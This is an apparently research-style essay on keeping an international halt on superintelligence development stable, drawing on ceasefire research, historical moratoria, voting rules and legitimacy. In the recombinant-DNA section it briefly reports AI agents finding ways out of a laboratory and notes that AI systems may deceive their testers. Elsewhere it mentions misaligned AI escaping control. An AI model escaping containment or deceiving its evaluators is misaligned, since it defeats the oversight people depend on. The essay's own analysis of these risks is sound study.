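Amodei's coalition offers other countries only part of this bargain. They would receive some of AI's benefits but no say in how the coalition uses its military superiority. To come closer to Ikenberry's model, the coalition could let them vote on what its most powerful systems may do and send inspectors to check that it follows the result.

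Even a generous offer of this kind might not last. Ikenberry's winners had two reasons to keep their word. They expected their advantage to fade, and they needed other countries' cooperation because ruling by force took a lot of resources. A superintelligence could remove both reasons. A leader that expected to stay ahead forever and could enforce its will with few resources would gain little by respecting institutions it had joined when it was weaker.

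### Which promises rivals could believe

Patell and Guest examine this problem from the rivals' side, asking how the US could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if it had the power to. They describe two obstacles. The first is that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that superintelligence has made immensely rich and strong. The second is that a government's intentions can change, because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

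If the US spent a fortune just to show goodwill, it would prove nothing. A government that secretly planned to dominate would spend the money as readily as an honest one, since it has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack. Only losses that depend on later behaviour can distinguish the two. In Patell and Guest's basic model, a promise restrains an aggressive government only if it would lose at least as much by breaking the promise as it would gain from domination. If domination is worth 50 and the damage to the country's reputation is 20, the government breaks its promise. Its reputation may also matter less once no other country can punish it.

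The US could start with fairly modest measures. It could have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could demand fuller reports on secret weapons programmes and require the president to consult it before a first strike. Patell and Guest think each measure would be weak alone but several together might reassure a rival. Some could backfire, because new rules for secret AI weapons would suggest such weapons were on the way.

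They also discuss three more speculative devices:

- Under an escrow, the US would place something valuable in another country's hands and lose it if it broke its promise. It could house AI chips abroad and use them remotely, while the host country kept the ability to seize or destroy them.
- Active shields are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. A simpler version would be a missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace.
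- Automatic degradation would disable key American systems, such as military data centres, if sensors detected an American first strike.

Each of these would be hard to make reliable. A superpower might recapture its chips by force, although it would have to attack the host country and its rival at the same time. It could also build new weapons without the limits. Someone might deceive the sensors, and an automatic penalty could then cripple a country that had done nothing wrong. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a milder automatic penalty. If a participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

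Rivals may not need complete reassurance, because they don't know that the US will get a decisive advantage. Suppose a rival counts being dominated as a loss of 100 and a preventive war as a loss of 30. It attacks only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 30%. If it is sure that the US will get a decisive advantage, the US must convince it that the chance of the US abusing that advantage is below 30%. But suppose it sees a 60% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if so, a 60% chance that the US will get it. The combined chance is 36%, so the rival will hold back as long as it thinks the chance of abuse is below about 83%.

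Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have since argued that states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest reply that this ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately. They have a good case while the outcome is uncertain. But they concede that trust-building measures would probably not be enough once a rival is sure that the US will get a lasting decisive advantage and that the US wants to abuse it.

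A promise is therefore most useful if, before its lead becomes decisive, the leader gives others real control over something it needs. An escrow that lasted several years beyond that point could give rivals time to catch up or negotiate. If the leader's advantage proved temporary, the leader would again have the reason Ikenberry gives for keeping its word. If the advantage was permanent and no physical limit held, the promise would last only as long as the leader wanted to keep it.

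### The four questions applied to the lead and the standoff

A lead doesn't remove the cause of the danger, and a lead that isn't decisive doesn't halt the danger either, since both the leader and its rivals can keep building AI. A decisive lead could stop the rivals, but the leader's own AI might still escape control. If the leader kept control of it, the danger of domination could become permanent.

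The motive to resume the race depends on how large the lead is. Until the lead is decisive, the leader wants to widen it, and its rivals want to catch up or attack. Once it is decisive, the rivals may still want to build their own AI but see no chance of success. Their capacity to build it would fall as the leader's grew, and any later agreement would reflect that imbalance.

Winning does not give the leader authority over other countries. It could gain some by sharing decisions with them, as the winners Ikenberry describes did, but it would have to share them while those countries could still refuse.

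The standoff also leaves the cause of the danger in place, because every major power could still build a superintelligence if the others let it. Fear of sabotage restrains them, but each still has a strong motive to try, either to dominate the others or to avoid being dominated.

The capacity to resume would probably grow during the standoff. Hendrycks and colleagues set no limit on the total number of chips and encourage Western countries to make more at home. Rivals would then have less time to respond, as in Gan's model.

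The standoff's weakest point is that each government decides for itself when a rival has gone too far and how to respond. Inspections could provide shared evidence, but two governments could still disagree about whether it justified an attack.

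## What made earlier ceasefires and moratoria last

The plans for halting AI draw on the same few safeguards against collapse: inspectors, limits on hardware, outside guarantors, and bodies to settle disputes. Governments have put similar terms into ceasefires for decades, and political scientists have studied which ones were associated with longer peace. Moratoria on risky or contested activities also provide evidence. There are fewer of them, but they more closely resemble a halt to AI.

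### Terms that went with longer peace

In the first Arab–Israeli war, one 1948 ceasefire failed within three months, but the next lasted for years. *Scraps of Paper?* (Fortna, 2003) asks whether the wording of such agreements makes any difference. A sceptic would say it doesn't, because enemies who want peace sign detailed agreements and would have kept the peace without them.

*Peace Agreement Provisions and the Durability of Peace* (Kane, 2019), a review for mediators, describes how Fortna tested whether stronger ceasefire agreements last longer. For 48 ceasefires in wars between states that ended between 1946 and 1997, she counted the years until fighting resumed. She rated an agreement as stronger the more mechanisms it contained to make attacking less attractive, make compliance easier to check, keep the armies apart, or deal with accidents before they escalated.

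She used hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that a ceasefire fails at a given time if it has survived until then. This let her include ceasefires that were still holding when her data ended. She also allowed for how decisively one side had won, how costly the war had been, and how strong the two sides were.

Peace lasted longer where agreements were stronger. Fortna singles out demilitarised zones, explicit third-party guarantees, peacekeeping, and joint commissions for resolving disputes. The political science site Good Authority explains that a demilitarised zone works partly by making accidents less likely. Both armies have to stay out of it, because a "buffer zone" that one army occupies doesn't separate the two sides.

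Kane found no detectable effect from two common terms, arms control and the withdrawal of forces from the ceasefire line. This raises doubts about AI plans that cap compute, since a compute cap is a form of arms control. But 48 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and a compute cap that left a country with few enough chips might prevent it from building a superintelligence at all, while armies that accept a limit on tanks after a war can usually still fight.

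Research on civil wars is more encouraging about inspection. Kane reports that Mattes and Savun studied 51 civil war ceasefires and found that war was less likely to return when third parties monitored the terms. Monitoring helped particularly when the two sides declared their military strength and the third party could verify these declarations. MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A also begin with countries declaring their chips and inspectors checking the declarations.

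Guarantees are harder to copy. Barbara Walter, whose work on civil wars Kane also reviews, called a guarantee weak if it consisted only of a public promise and strong if it came with at least 10,000 troops. Settlements with stronger guarantees more often lasted five years. No country could send the equivalent of those troops to protect the United States and China from each other. The two countries would have to guarantee their own agreement, which is why MIRI's draft relies on strikes by member countries and Plan A on mutual destruction of chips.

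A joint commission would be much easier to arrange, but Plan A doesn't have one. Fortna's result suggests this omission is worse than it looks, because a commission can help keep the peace even without its own army.

### When outsiders force a ceasefire

An agreement can have good inspectors and still fail because one side expects to do better by fighting. In *Making and Keeping Peace*, Werner and Yuen (2005) argue that research on strong agreements had paid too little attention to this risk. They accept that monitoring and penalties help, but think it may matter more whether the terms match what each side could expect from another war.

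They support this with two findings. Ceasefires brought about by third-party pressure, which they call "unnatural", were significantly more likely to fail. Ceasefires lasted longer after wars in which the battles had consistently gone one way. In such a war, both sides have learned roughly what they would get by continuing to fight. If outsiders stop the fighting while the outcome is still in doubt, each side may believe it was about to win.

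The kind of outside pressure also matters. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina, 2020) compared ceasefires from 1914 to 2001 that had come under pressure with similar ones that hadn't. Ceasefires under diplomatic pressure were more likely to break down, while those under military pressure tended to last longer. Economic pressure had no lasting effect. One plausible reason is that an outsider who has committed forces is more likely to stay interested than one who has only issued a statement.

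A halt in AI development would stop a contest whose outcome is still uncertain. American leaders may expect to win a race to superintelligence, while Chinese leaders may expect to catch up, and nothing has yet proved either wrong. If public alarm after an accident pushed both governments into a treaty, the treaty would resemble Werner and Yuen's unnatural ceasefires. When the alarm faded, each government would still have its old estimate of its chances.

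Generals usually learn what a war will bring by fighting it, but governments can't safely learn about superintelligence by building it. They would need another way to reach a common estimate, such as shared experiments or tests that both sides trust. If both sides concluded from these that a race would probably kill everyone, an early halt could rest on the kind of agreement that a long war produces. If only one side did, the halt would be as fragile as before.

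In *Ensuring Peace*, Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008) extended Fortna's data to cover ceasefires from 1914 to 2001 and found that the strength of an agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted. Peace lasted longer when the war ended with a foreign power replacing the loser's government. This effect faded over time if the victor installed a puppet government, but not if it installed a democracy.

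This may lend some support to the case for a decisive lead, since replacing a government requires overwhelming power. But peace lasted longer under governments that had a claim to represent their own people, and every case in the data began with a war, which an AI end state is supposed to prevent.

### What such correlations can establish

Suppose there have been 100 wars, and the text of a peace agreement has no effect on whether peace holds. After 50 of the wars, peace is easy to keep and holds 80% of the time. After the other 50, it is hard to keep and holds 40% of the time. If diplomats sign strong agreements after 40 of the easy cases and 10 of the hard ones, and weak agreements after the rest, peace will hold in 36 of the 50 cases with strong agreements (72%) and 24 of the 50 with weak ones (48%). The strong agreements look much better only because diplomats signed most of them where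 peace was easy to keep.

Comparing success rates can also make a useful treaty look harmful. Suppose strong agreements raise the chance of peace by 10 percentage points, but diplomats use them mostly after hard wars. If strong agreements follow 40 hard wars and 10 easy ones, peace holds in 29 of the 50 cases, or 58%. Weak agreements, signed after 40 easy wars and 10 hard ones, hold in 72%.

A researcher can correct for this by comparing wars of similar difficulty, which is roughly what Fortna's controls do. But she can control only for what she can measure, and nobody has a good measure of how sincerely a government wanted peace when it signed. Walter similarly worried that outsiders might offer guarantees only where peace was already likely. She went back to 17 civil wars in which the parties had tried to negotiate, and found that the arrival and departure of foreign troops was directly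 related to whether the parties carried out the agreement. This makes it more likely that the guarantees had a real effect, but doesn't prove that they did.

When Lo and colleagues added earlier wars and other explanations to much the same kind of data as Fortna's, the main effect nearly disappeared. This is another reason it would be rash to predict how many years a joint commission would add to an AI treaty. The studies are more useful for identifying what a halt lacks. A halt between rivals who both expect to win, with no dispute procedure or outside check, has most of the features these researchers associate with failure.

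Ceasefires also offer little evidence about whether a halt can last when the thing it forbids keeps getting more valuable, because the territory two armies have fought over is usually worth about the same ten years later. This condition matters a great deal for AI, and the histories of four moratoria offer clearer evidence about it.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974

In July 1974, eleven molecular biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that would join DNA from tumour viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Berg and his colleagues feared that such bacteria might escape and infect people.

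The pause on experiments would last until scientists had either assessed the hazards better or developed adequate ways to prevent the molecules from spreading. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, so there was a planned time to consider ending the pause.

Nobody inspected laboratories. A scientist who broke the moratorium might have been first to an important result, but getting the reward would have required publishing, which would have revealed the breach. The field was also small, and most of it depended on public grants.

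About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and decided that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead if precautions matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more tightly sealed laboratories and bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside the lab. A few experiments remained off limits. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents failed to occur.

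The scientists at Asilomar agreed on rules for working with recombinant DNA while they found out whether it was safe, and they could loosen or tighten those rules. This avoided the problem that critics see in open-ended AI pauses, where nobody can ever supply the proof needed to end them.

The potential rewards of the technique grew enormously soon afterwards. Genentech, one of the first companies to use it commercially, started in 1976 and had made human insulin in bacteria by 1978. Competition strained the rules almost at once. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a DNA carrier before the authorities had certified it. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The rules survived because following them delayed the researchers but did not prevent them from gaining the rewards.

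Almost everyone who could vote on ending the moratorium at Asilomar was a scientist, and the meeting largely set aside deliberate misuse and wider ethical questions. Some people who lived near the laboratories objected. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents considered them. The council then allowed the work under somewhat stricter rules than the national ones.

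This success would be hard to repeat with AI. A company can profit from a forbidden training method without telling anyone about it. AI agents can also look for ways out of the laboratory, which weakened bacteria don't do, and OpenAI's agents found several in 2026. Biologists could learn from cautious early experiments whether the danger was real, but with AI that works only while the systems are too weak to deceive the people testing them.

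### Nuclear tests, 1958–1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty in November 1958, just after they began negotiating a ban in Geneva. President Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for a year at a time, provided the Soviet Union did the same and the talks made progress on inspection. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests after the talks opened and then stopped.

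In effect, the moratorium could end whenever one government changed its mind. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, but would give notice first. The Soviet government had said it would not test again unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

The talks were mainly about inspection. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides had recommended a network of about 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which they thought could detect explosions down to about five kilotons. New American data then suggested that underground tests were harder to detect than the experts had believed. The governments could not agree on how often inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor, and nobody built the network.

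Meanwhile, both countries had more and more to gain from testing. They were replacing bombers with long-range missiles, which needed lighter warheads, and each month without tests added to the stock of untested designs. On 30 August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It exploded the first bomb two days later and dozens more that autumn, including the largest ever tested.

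The Soviet Union prepared in secret to break the nuclear testing moratorium in 1961, though it could not have hidden the large atmospheric explosions that followed. The United States carried out an underground test within two weeks of the breach, but took almost eight months to begin a new series in the atmosphere. President Kennedy complained in March 1962 that a free country couldn't keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen. He said that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

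This roughly matches Gan's model of an AI pause, in which the response window shrinks as one side quietly prepares. It also exposes a gap in the usual case for monitoring, because better detectors would not have stopped a government willing to resume openly. To deter it, the other powers would have needed either to see the preparations or to be equally ready, and equal readiness would have made the moratorium easier for everyone to abandon.

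In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could detect such tests from a distance, so they didn't need inspectors on each other's soil. The ban lasted partly because weapons designers accepted it, since it left underground tests legal. Those tests continued for decades.

A similar bargain for AI would forbid only what other countries can see, such as huge training runs, and leave small experiments alone. But small AI experiments steadily make a given number of chips more dangerous, whereas underground tests did not make the banned tests any more attractive. The stakes of a breach may also be higher. In 1961 both superpowers already had hydrogen bombs, so neither could have disarmed the other even with a long lead in testing, but an equally long lead in AI might let one country disarm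 another.

### Commercial whaling, 1982

The International Whaling Commission regulates whaling under a 1946 convention. In 1982 its members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to reduce all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. Whalers had hunted several species almost to extinction, and scientists disagreed about how many whales of other species could be safely caught.

The text looks like a temporary measure. It provides for a review based on the best scientific advice, and the Commission was to assess the effects of the ban and consider other limits "by 1990 at the latest". But the text doesn't state what result would end the ban, and the ban doesn't lapse if the members fail to agree.

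The scientists did most of what the text required. They estimated the size of several populations, devised a cautious formula for setting catch limits, and tested it in computer simulations. The chairman of the scientific committee resigned in 1993 when the Commission still would not adopt the formula. A year later the Commission accepted it in principle, but refused to use it until members agreed on an inspection system, which they never did. By then many governments opposed commercial whaling whatever scientists found about whale numbers.

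The voting rule helped the whaling moratorium last. Changing the catch limits takes three quarters of the votes cast. Opponents of whaling had 78% in 1982, just enough to pass the ban, and afterwards they needed only slightly more than a quarter to keep it in place. This is the clearest example of what critics of an indefinite AI pause fear, and it happened because the drafters made the review compulsory but left continuation as the default.

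MIRI's draft treaty, with its two vetoes, would create an even stronger default in favor of continuing the halt. The opposite default, in which a halt expires unless renewed, has its own weakness because a minority can block renewal. If the whaling moratorium had needed renewal under the Commission's three-quarters rule, slightly more than a quarter of the voting members could have ended it at the first vote.

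Members who disliked the whaling moratorium had legal ways around it. A government could lodge an objection and remain unbound, as Norway did before it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. It could also issue permits for scientific whaling, as Japan did for three decades. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for purposes of scientific research. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. A treaty on AI that exempted safety research would need a better way of deciding what counts as research.

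Inspection of whaling had a poor record. Before the moratorium, Soviet fleets concealed about 180,000 whales from the International Whaling Commission over roughly 25 years, with Soviet inspectors on board. In the 1990s, outside biologists found a way to check without anyone's permission. They analysed DNA from whale meat on sale in Japan and found protected species among it.

The moratorium survived all this mainly because there was less and less to gain by breaking it. Vegetable oils and petroleum products had replaced whale oil. The Japanese ate more than 200,000 tonnes of whale meat a year in the early 1960s, but only a few thousand tonnes in recent years. Governments that still hunted whales did so as much for national pride or coastal jobs as for profit. They also did limited harm to other countries, because killing several hundred whales gives a country no power over its neighbours.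 Other countries could therefore tolerate a defector, which they could not do if it were building a superintelligence.

### Territorial claims in Antarctica, 1959

Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica in the first half of the twentieth century, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1952, Argentine forces at Hope Bay fired over the heads of a British party trying to land. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims, recognised nobody else's, and reserved the right to make their own.

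The Antarctic Treaty, which twelve governments signed in 1959, halted the dispute over who owns Antarctica without settling it, and the halt has been very stable. Under Article IV, no party gives up its claim or recognises anyone else's. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty removes the reward for using the halt to get ahead, because a new base has no legal value as evidence of ownership. Otherwise, each government would have had reason to build bases and plant flags while it waited, so that it could argue from a stronger position later. Governments don't rely on this completely. Argentina and Chile have both housed families at their Antarctic bases, and the first child known to have been born on the continent was born at an Argentine base in 1978.

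The treaty has no end date. Since 1991, any voting country could have called a conference to review it, and none has. Its inspection rules are much stronger than those of the other three moratoria. Each voting country may send observers to any station at any time, with complete freedom of access, and may fly over any area. Countries could accept this openness more easily because the treaty also bans military bases and weapons tests, so there was little to hide at the stations.

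A country would have gained little by breaking the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, when Antarctica was useful mostly for science. That began to change in the 1970s, as high oil prices made governments wonder what lay under the ice. They spent most of the 1980s negotiating a convention to regulate mining. Australia and France then refused to ratify it, and in 1991 the treaty's members agreed to ban mining altogether. From 2048, any member with voting rights can ask for a review of the ban, but the members can't lift it unless binding rules for mining are in place.

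The freeze on territorial claims in Antarctica lasted even as the territory became more valuable, because the treaty's members met regularly and could ban mining before anyone had started. Britain and Argentina both stayed in the treaty even after they fought a war in 1982 over the Falkland Islands, just north of the treaty area. But nobody has yet found a mineral deposit in Antarctica that would be worth the cost of extraction, so the mining ban has not been seriously tested.

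An AI halt has no equivalent of Article IV, because the chips and methods that a country acquired during the halt would be fully useful to it afterward. Plan A's provision for destroying chips comes closest, but training methods would still work regardless of what the parties declared.

### Whether the prize grew

| | Who could end it or resume | Gain from resuming, as time passed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
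| Recombinant DNA | Scientists in the field | Grew quickly, mostly after the moratorium | Lifted for most work after seven months |
| Nuclear tests | Any one of three governments | Grew | Collapsed after 34 months |
| Whaling | Three quarters of the votes cast | Shrank | Still in force, with defectors |
| Antarctic claims | All the voting members, or a review conference | Small, then seemed to grow | Still in force |

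Inspection alone doesn't explain these results. Biologists complied with the recombinant DNA moratorium for months without inspection, and whaling stayed rare after decades of false reports. The nuclear test moratorium failed even though the breach was easy to detect. A formal treaty wasn't always necessary either, since the recombinant DNA moratorium began as a letter.

Changes in how much the parties wanted the prize fit these cases better. The whaling ban lasted because hardly anyone still wanted the whales, though its critics say it has outlived its purpose. Under the test moratorium, weapons designers had more reason to resume testing each month and got nothing in exchange for waiting. Four cases chosen for their contrasting outcomes can't establish a general rule, and the Berlin crisis might have ended the test moratorium regardless of what the designers wanted. But Powell's model of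 war supports the same explanation.

The gain from resuming would probably grow faster for AI development than it did in any of the four earlier cases. If compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's example, a country could use 16 times as much compute in a breakout after two years. Limits on chip production and research would slow that growth.

Where an agreement survived even as the potential gains from breaking it grew, its members changed the rules in time. The biologists lifted most of their ban before industry arrived and gave researchers a lawful way to get the same results. The Antarctic countries banned mining while it was still hypothetical. Both groups had a meeting where they could change the rules, and neither let a single member block a change, though the Antarctic countries came close because they normally decide by consensus.

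Governments could follow the biologists' example with AI only if researchers found precautions that worked on stronger systems. Otherwise, a legal way to pursue the benefits of those systems would also bring the danger. Following the Antarctic example would require less scientific progress but be politically harder, because governments would have to forbid the next step before anyone knew how much it was worth. In AI, several companies already have a fair idea of its worth, and investors have paid for the data centres needed to take it.

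## What a settlement must decide, and whose consent it needs

The members of the Antarctic Treaty could ban mining in time because they already had a meeting with the power to decide. Governments that halted AI development would need such a body sooner, because a halt leaves at least five questions open:

- Who may build more capable AI, and when?
- Who judges whether it is safe, and how safe does it have to be?
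- How do countries and individuals share the wealth and power it brings?
- Who decides whether somebody has broken the rules, and what happens then?
- How can the members change the rules?

The question about safety depends on values as well as engineering, because waiting does harm even if a halt works perfectly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes this point in a 2026 essay on restraining AI. During a halt, people keep dying of causes that a safe superintelligence might have prevented, and the world stays exposed to pandemics and nuclear war. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1% a year.

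Suppose each further year of research cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe by half a percentage point. A government that counted only people alive today would restart, because those people would lose more than they gained from another year's delay, while a government that cared mainly about humanity's long-term survival would keep waiting. The two could vote differently on a restart even if they agreed on every test result. Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight and favours at least a few years of delay, but he thinks it would be a mistake to demand something like a formal proof of safety before any restart.

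### Three ways to answer the questions

Researchers might remove the danger, the parties might accept an institution that decides for them, or one party might impose its own answers.

Removing the danger would take reliable alignment and strong defences against AI systems that people built badly or intended to misuse. If both became cheap and widely available, governments would have much less reason to forbid large training runs. But an aligned AI still does what somebody wants. Two rival governments might both hold back for fear of losing control of a superintelligence. If researchers then published a method for making it obedient, each government could build one that served it, and would know that its rival could too. The method would remove the risk of an accident, but also the fear that had made both governments hold back.

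This is why Delaney and colleagues count takeover by misaligned AI and the concentration of power as separate risks. Good defences would help with both if every country had them, but whoever developed them first would have to be willing to share them.

Some people hope that a superintelligence could answer the remaining questions better than any committee. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, tests this idea against six standards that political theorists and AI safety researchers apply to those in authority, and finds serious failures on four. He thinks careful design could fix two, by limiting what the AI may decide and by making the arrangement robust under stress. He sees no fix for the other two, which are that citizens could not follow the AI's reasons and could not effectively contest the decisions of something permanently more capable than they are.

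Rost also draws on what the philosopher David Estlund calls the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that knowing best gives someone the right to rule. Human experts can make the same mistake. A panel of alignment researchers may be the best judge of how likely a system is to escape control, but that doesn't entitle the panel to decide how much risk everyone else should accept.

A country with a decisive lead could impose answers to all five questions, and they would hold as long as it could enforce them. The victors of the First World War imposed strict limits on the German army, and Germany began evading them almost immediately. The victors Ikenberry studied built more lasting settlements when they also accepted limits on their own power, but a country with a permanent lead would have little reason to do that.

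### Who sits on the deciding body

An institution can settle the dispute only if its members accept decisions they dislike, which they are more likely to do if they helped make them. MIRI's draft treaty gives the decisions to the United States and China. There is a good practical case for this, since these two could most easily wreck an agreement, and two governments can bargain faster than 190. But they have only about a fifth of the world's people, and everyone else would suffer just as much from a mistake. Some of the excluded countries also control things the halt depends on, such as the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories used to make advanced chips.

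A larger body could divide the work. Scientists would estimate the risk of a proposed training run, and governments would vote on whether to accept that risk. Inspectors would report suspected breaches to a tribunal. Companies could give evidence but probably shouldn't vote, because they would profit from approval.

### One training method under three voting rules

A single dispute can illustrate the choice of voting rule. Suppose American researchers find a training method that cuts the cost of building a medical AI, or a dangerous one, by 90%. The United States wants to permit the method. China wants to block it, partly because American companies would benefit most. Under the treaty, nobody may use a new method until the deciding body approves it.

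The body in this example has six members with 100 votes between them. The United States and China have 30 each, the European Union 16, India 12, and Japan and Brazil 6 each. The table shows what happens under three possible rules.

| Who wants to permit the method | Unanimity | Veto for the US and China only | Two-thirds of the weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone except China | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted (70 votes) |
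| Everyone except China and Brazil | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden (64 votes) |
| Only the US and China | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden (60 votes) |

Unanimity protects every member from being outvoted, but it also lets any member block the rest. Brazil might have no objection to the method and still withhold its vote until it got a trade concession. The problem grows with the membership. If each member independently approved nine proposals in ten, six members would unanimously approve about 53% of proposals, and twenty members only about 12%.

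Unanimity is also less cautious than it looks. If the treaty permitted every method until all members agreed to ban it, the United States alone could keep this one legal. Governments drafting the treaty would therefore fight hardest over whether methods were permitted or banned by default.

If the two powers each have a veto, the other four members can't break a deadlock between the two, even if all four agree. They also can't stop the two powers from permitting a method that the four consider reckless. After losing a few such votes, the European Union might stop enforcing export controls on chipmaking equipment, and the treaty would lose one of its best means of control.

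Weighted voting breaks some of these deadlocks, but it can drive out a member the treaty needs. If everyone else outvotes China, China has to choose between obeying and leaving with its chips and engineers. It might stay if it expected to win later votes, but probably not if it expected to lose them all. The two powers might also leave together if the other members kept blocking methods that both powers wanted. Raising the threshold to 75 votes would keep both in by letting either block a decision alone, but that largely restores the two-power veto.

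Governments have tried mixed rules. The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Since a 1990 amendment, its members can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. The vote requires a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developed countries and a majority of the developing ones, and the result binds every member. In practice, the members have reached these decisions by consensus, perhaps partly because they knew that a vote was possible.

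An AI treaty could similarly require a majority of the countries that build frontier AI and a majority of those that don't. But as long as only two countries were at the frontier, a majority of the builders would mean both of them, so each would keep its veto.

A temporary veto might work better at first. Either power could suspend a new method for, say, 90 days while scientists examined it, but would need other members' votes to extend the suspension. China would have time to make its case, though it could still lose. It might still leave the agreement, but it wouldn't be outvoted without warning. In Plan A's dispute over continual learning, a temporary veto would also give the two presidents an alternative to threatening each other.

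### Appeals, reviews and paying for a lost lead

A member accused of cheating needs somewhere to appeal, or it will treat the accusation as a political attack. The appeal also has to be quick. In Gan's example of a pause, the response window after a year is less than nine months, so a tribunal that took a year to rule might do so after the breakout had succeeded. The suspected work would have to stop during the appeal, and the other members could compensate the accused if it won.

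An appeal body is easy to disable if every member has to approve its judges. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments until too few judges remained. A treaty could avoid this by having an outside court fill vacancies that members leave open too long.

Review dates need similar care, since the whaling moratorium had one and it changed nothing. Carlsmith doesn't expect a single moment when researchers solve alignment and the halt ends. He would apply the restraint again at each new level of capability, with standards that developers can realistically meet. The standards might also have to change if an illegal project was catching up, since waiting for near-certainty would then leave the least careful developer in the lead. A review at each level would suit this approach better than one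 large decision years later, though it would also give members more occasions to disagree.

The leading country has the most to give up, so it may want more than an equal share of the gains from an agreement. Suppose that control over advanced AI is worth 100 and that the leader is sure to win the race unless it ends in disaster. If the leader puts the chance of disaster at 30%, racing is worth 70 to it. An agreement that split the gains equally and carried a 5% risk of disaster would be worth only 47.5 to it. To match the value of racing, the leader would need about 74 of the 100 instead of 50. The rival would still gain from accepting the other 26, because it expected to get nothing from losing the race.

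If the leader instead put the chance of disaster at 60%, racing would be worth only 40 to it, and equal shares would be enough. A government that takes the danger seriously therefore has a reason to play down its fears while it bargains.

The others could compensate the leader with money, patents, guaranteed access to future systems, or extra votes. But the leader would be giving up a lead it can't easily recover, and the others could stop compensating it once that lead was gone. This is the commitment problem again, and the remedy would be to put a large part of the compensation beyond the others' control at the start.

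Many Americans would object that the agreement helped an authoritarian rival catch up, and this may be a bigger obstacle than money. Carlsmith thinks AI safety advocates have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off. In principle, a halt could keep every country in its current position, but he expects that in practice the democracies would often lose some or all of their lead.

### Whether two powers may decide for everyone

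Fear can make countries obey an institution, but a settlement also needs their acceptance. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane call an institution legitimate if it has a right to make rules and seek compliance with them. Those it addresses must also have reason to comply even when a particular rule doesn't suit them.

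They reject two simpler tests. The consent of states isn't enough, because many governments don't represent their people and weak states often can't afford to refuse. Worldwide democracy would be too much to ask, since nobody knows how to create it soon. Their own standard lies between the two:

- Democratic states give their continuing consent.
- The institution does not persist in serious injustice, such as violating basic human rights.
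- It provides benefits that people could not get from a feasible alternative.
- It does roughly what it claims to do, by the procedures it claims to follow.
- It gives outsiders reliable information, so that they can judge its work, challenge its goals and press for changes.

The strongest argument for a body run by the United States and China would be its benefits. If it prevented a catastrophe and no wider agreement was available in time, even the countries it excluded would have good reason to comply. That argument would weaken once a wider body became feasible.

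It would do badly on consent. Only the United States, of the two, is a democracy, and India, Japan and the members of the European Union would have no vote. MIRI's draft would also bind countries that never joined, by force if necessary, and a country that complies to avoid being bombed has not consented.

The other criteria depend on how the two governments behaved. Inspectors could respect people's rights, but a ban on research would give both governments an excuse to watch and punish critics. The body would fail to do what it claimed if either government quietly exempted its own military projects. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because much of the evidence would be secret.

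Buchanan and Keohane hold that an institution has a stronger claim the more of the criteria it meets, though not every criterion is strictly necessary. By that standard, two powers could probably justify an emergency halt of a year or two, but their claim to run one for decades would be much weaker. They could strengthen it by publishing their evidence, letting other countries appeal, and admitting new voting members on a fixed date.

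Some might object to a two-power veto even if the two powers used it well. Rost uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of domination, under which one party dominates another if it could interfere arbitrarily, whether or not it ever does. By that definition, the two powers would dominate every other country, however wisely they voted.

### How restraint can concentrate power

Carlsmith supports serious efforts to restrain AI development, but he worries most that they might concentrate power. He does not think every kind of restraint has this effect. A company that drops out of the race gains no power over anyone. He also worries little about most domestic regulation, because the agency that approves a product need not control it. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft but does not build them, and several manufacturers still compete.

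This arrangement is hard to copy between rival states. Suppose an American company wants to train a stronger model and asks an international agency for approval. The company has to explain why the model will be safe, which may mean disclosing its most valuable methods. Some of the agency's staff come from China, or might secretly work for it, so the American government assumes everything they see will reach Beijing. If China is also running a hidden project, each application speeds up that project and shortens the time the halt can last.

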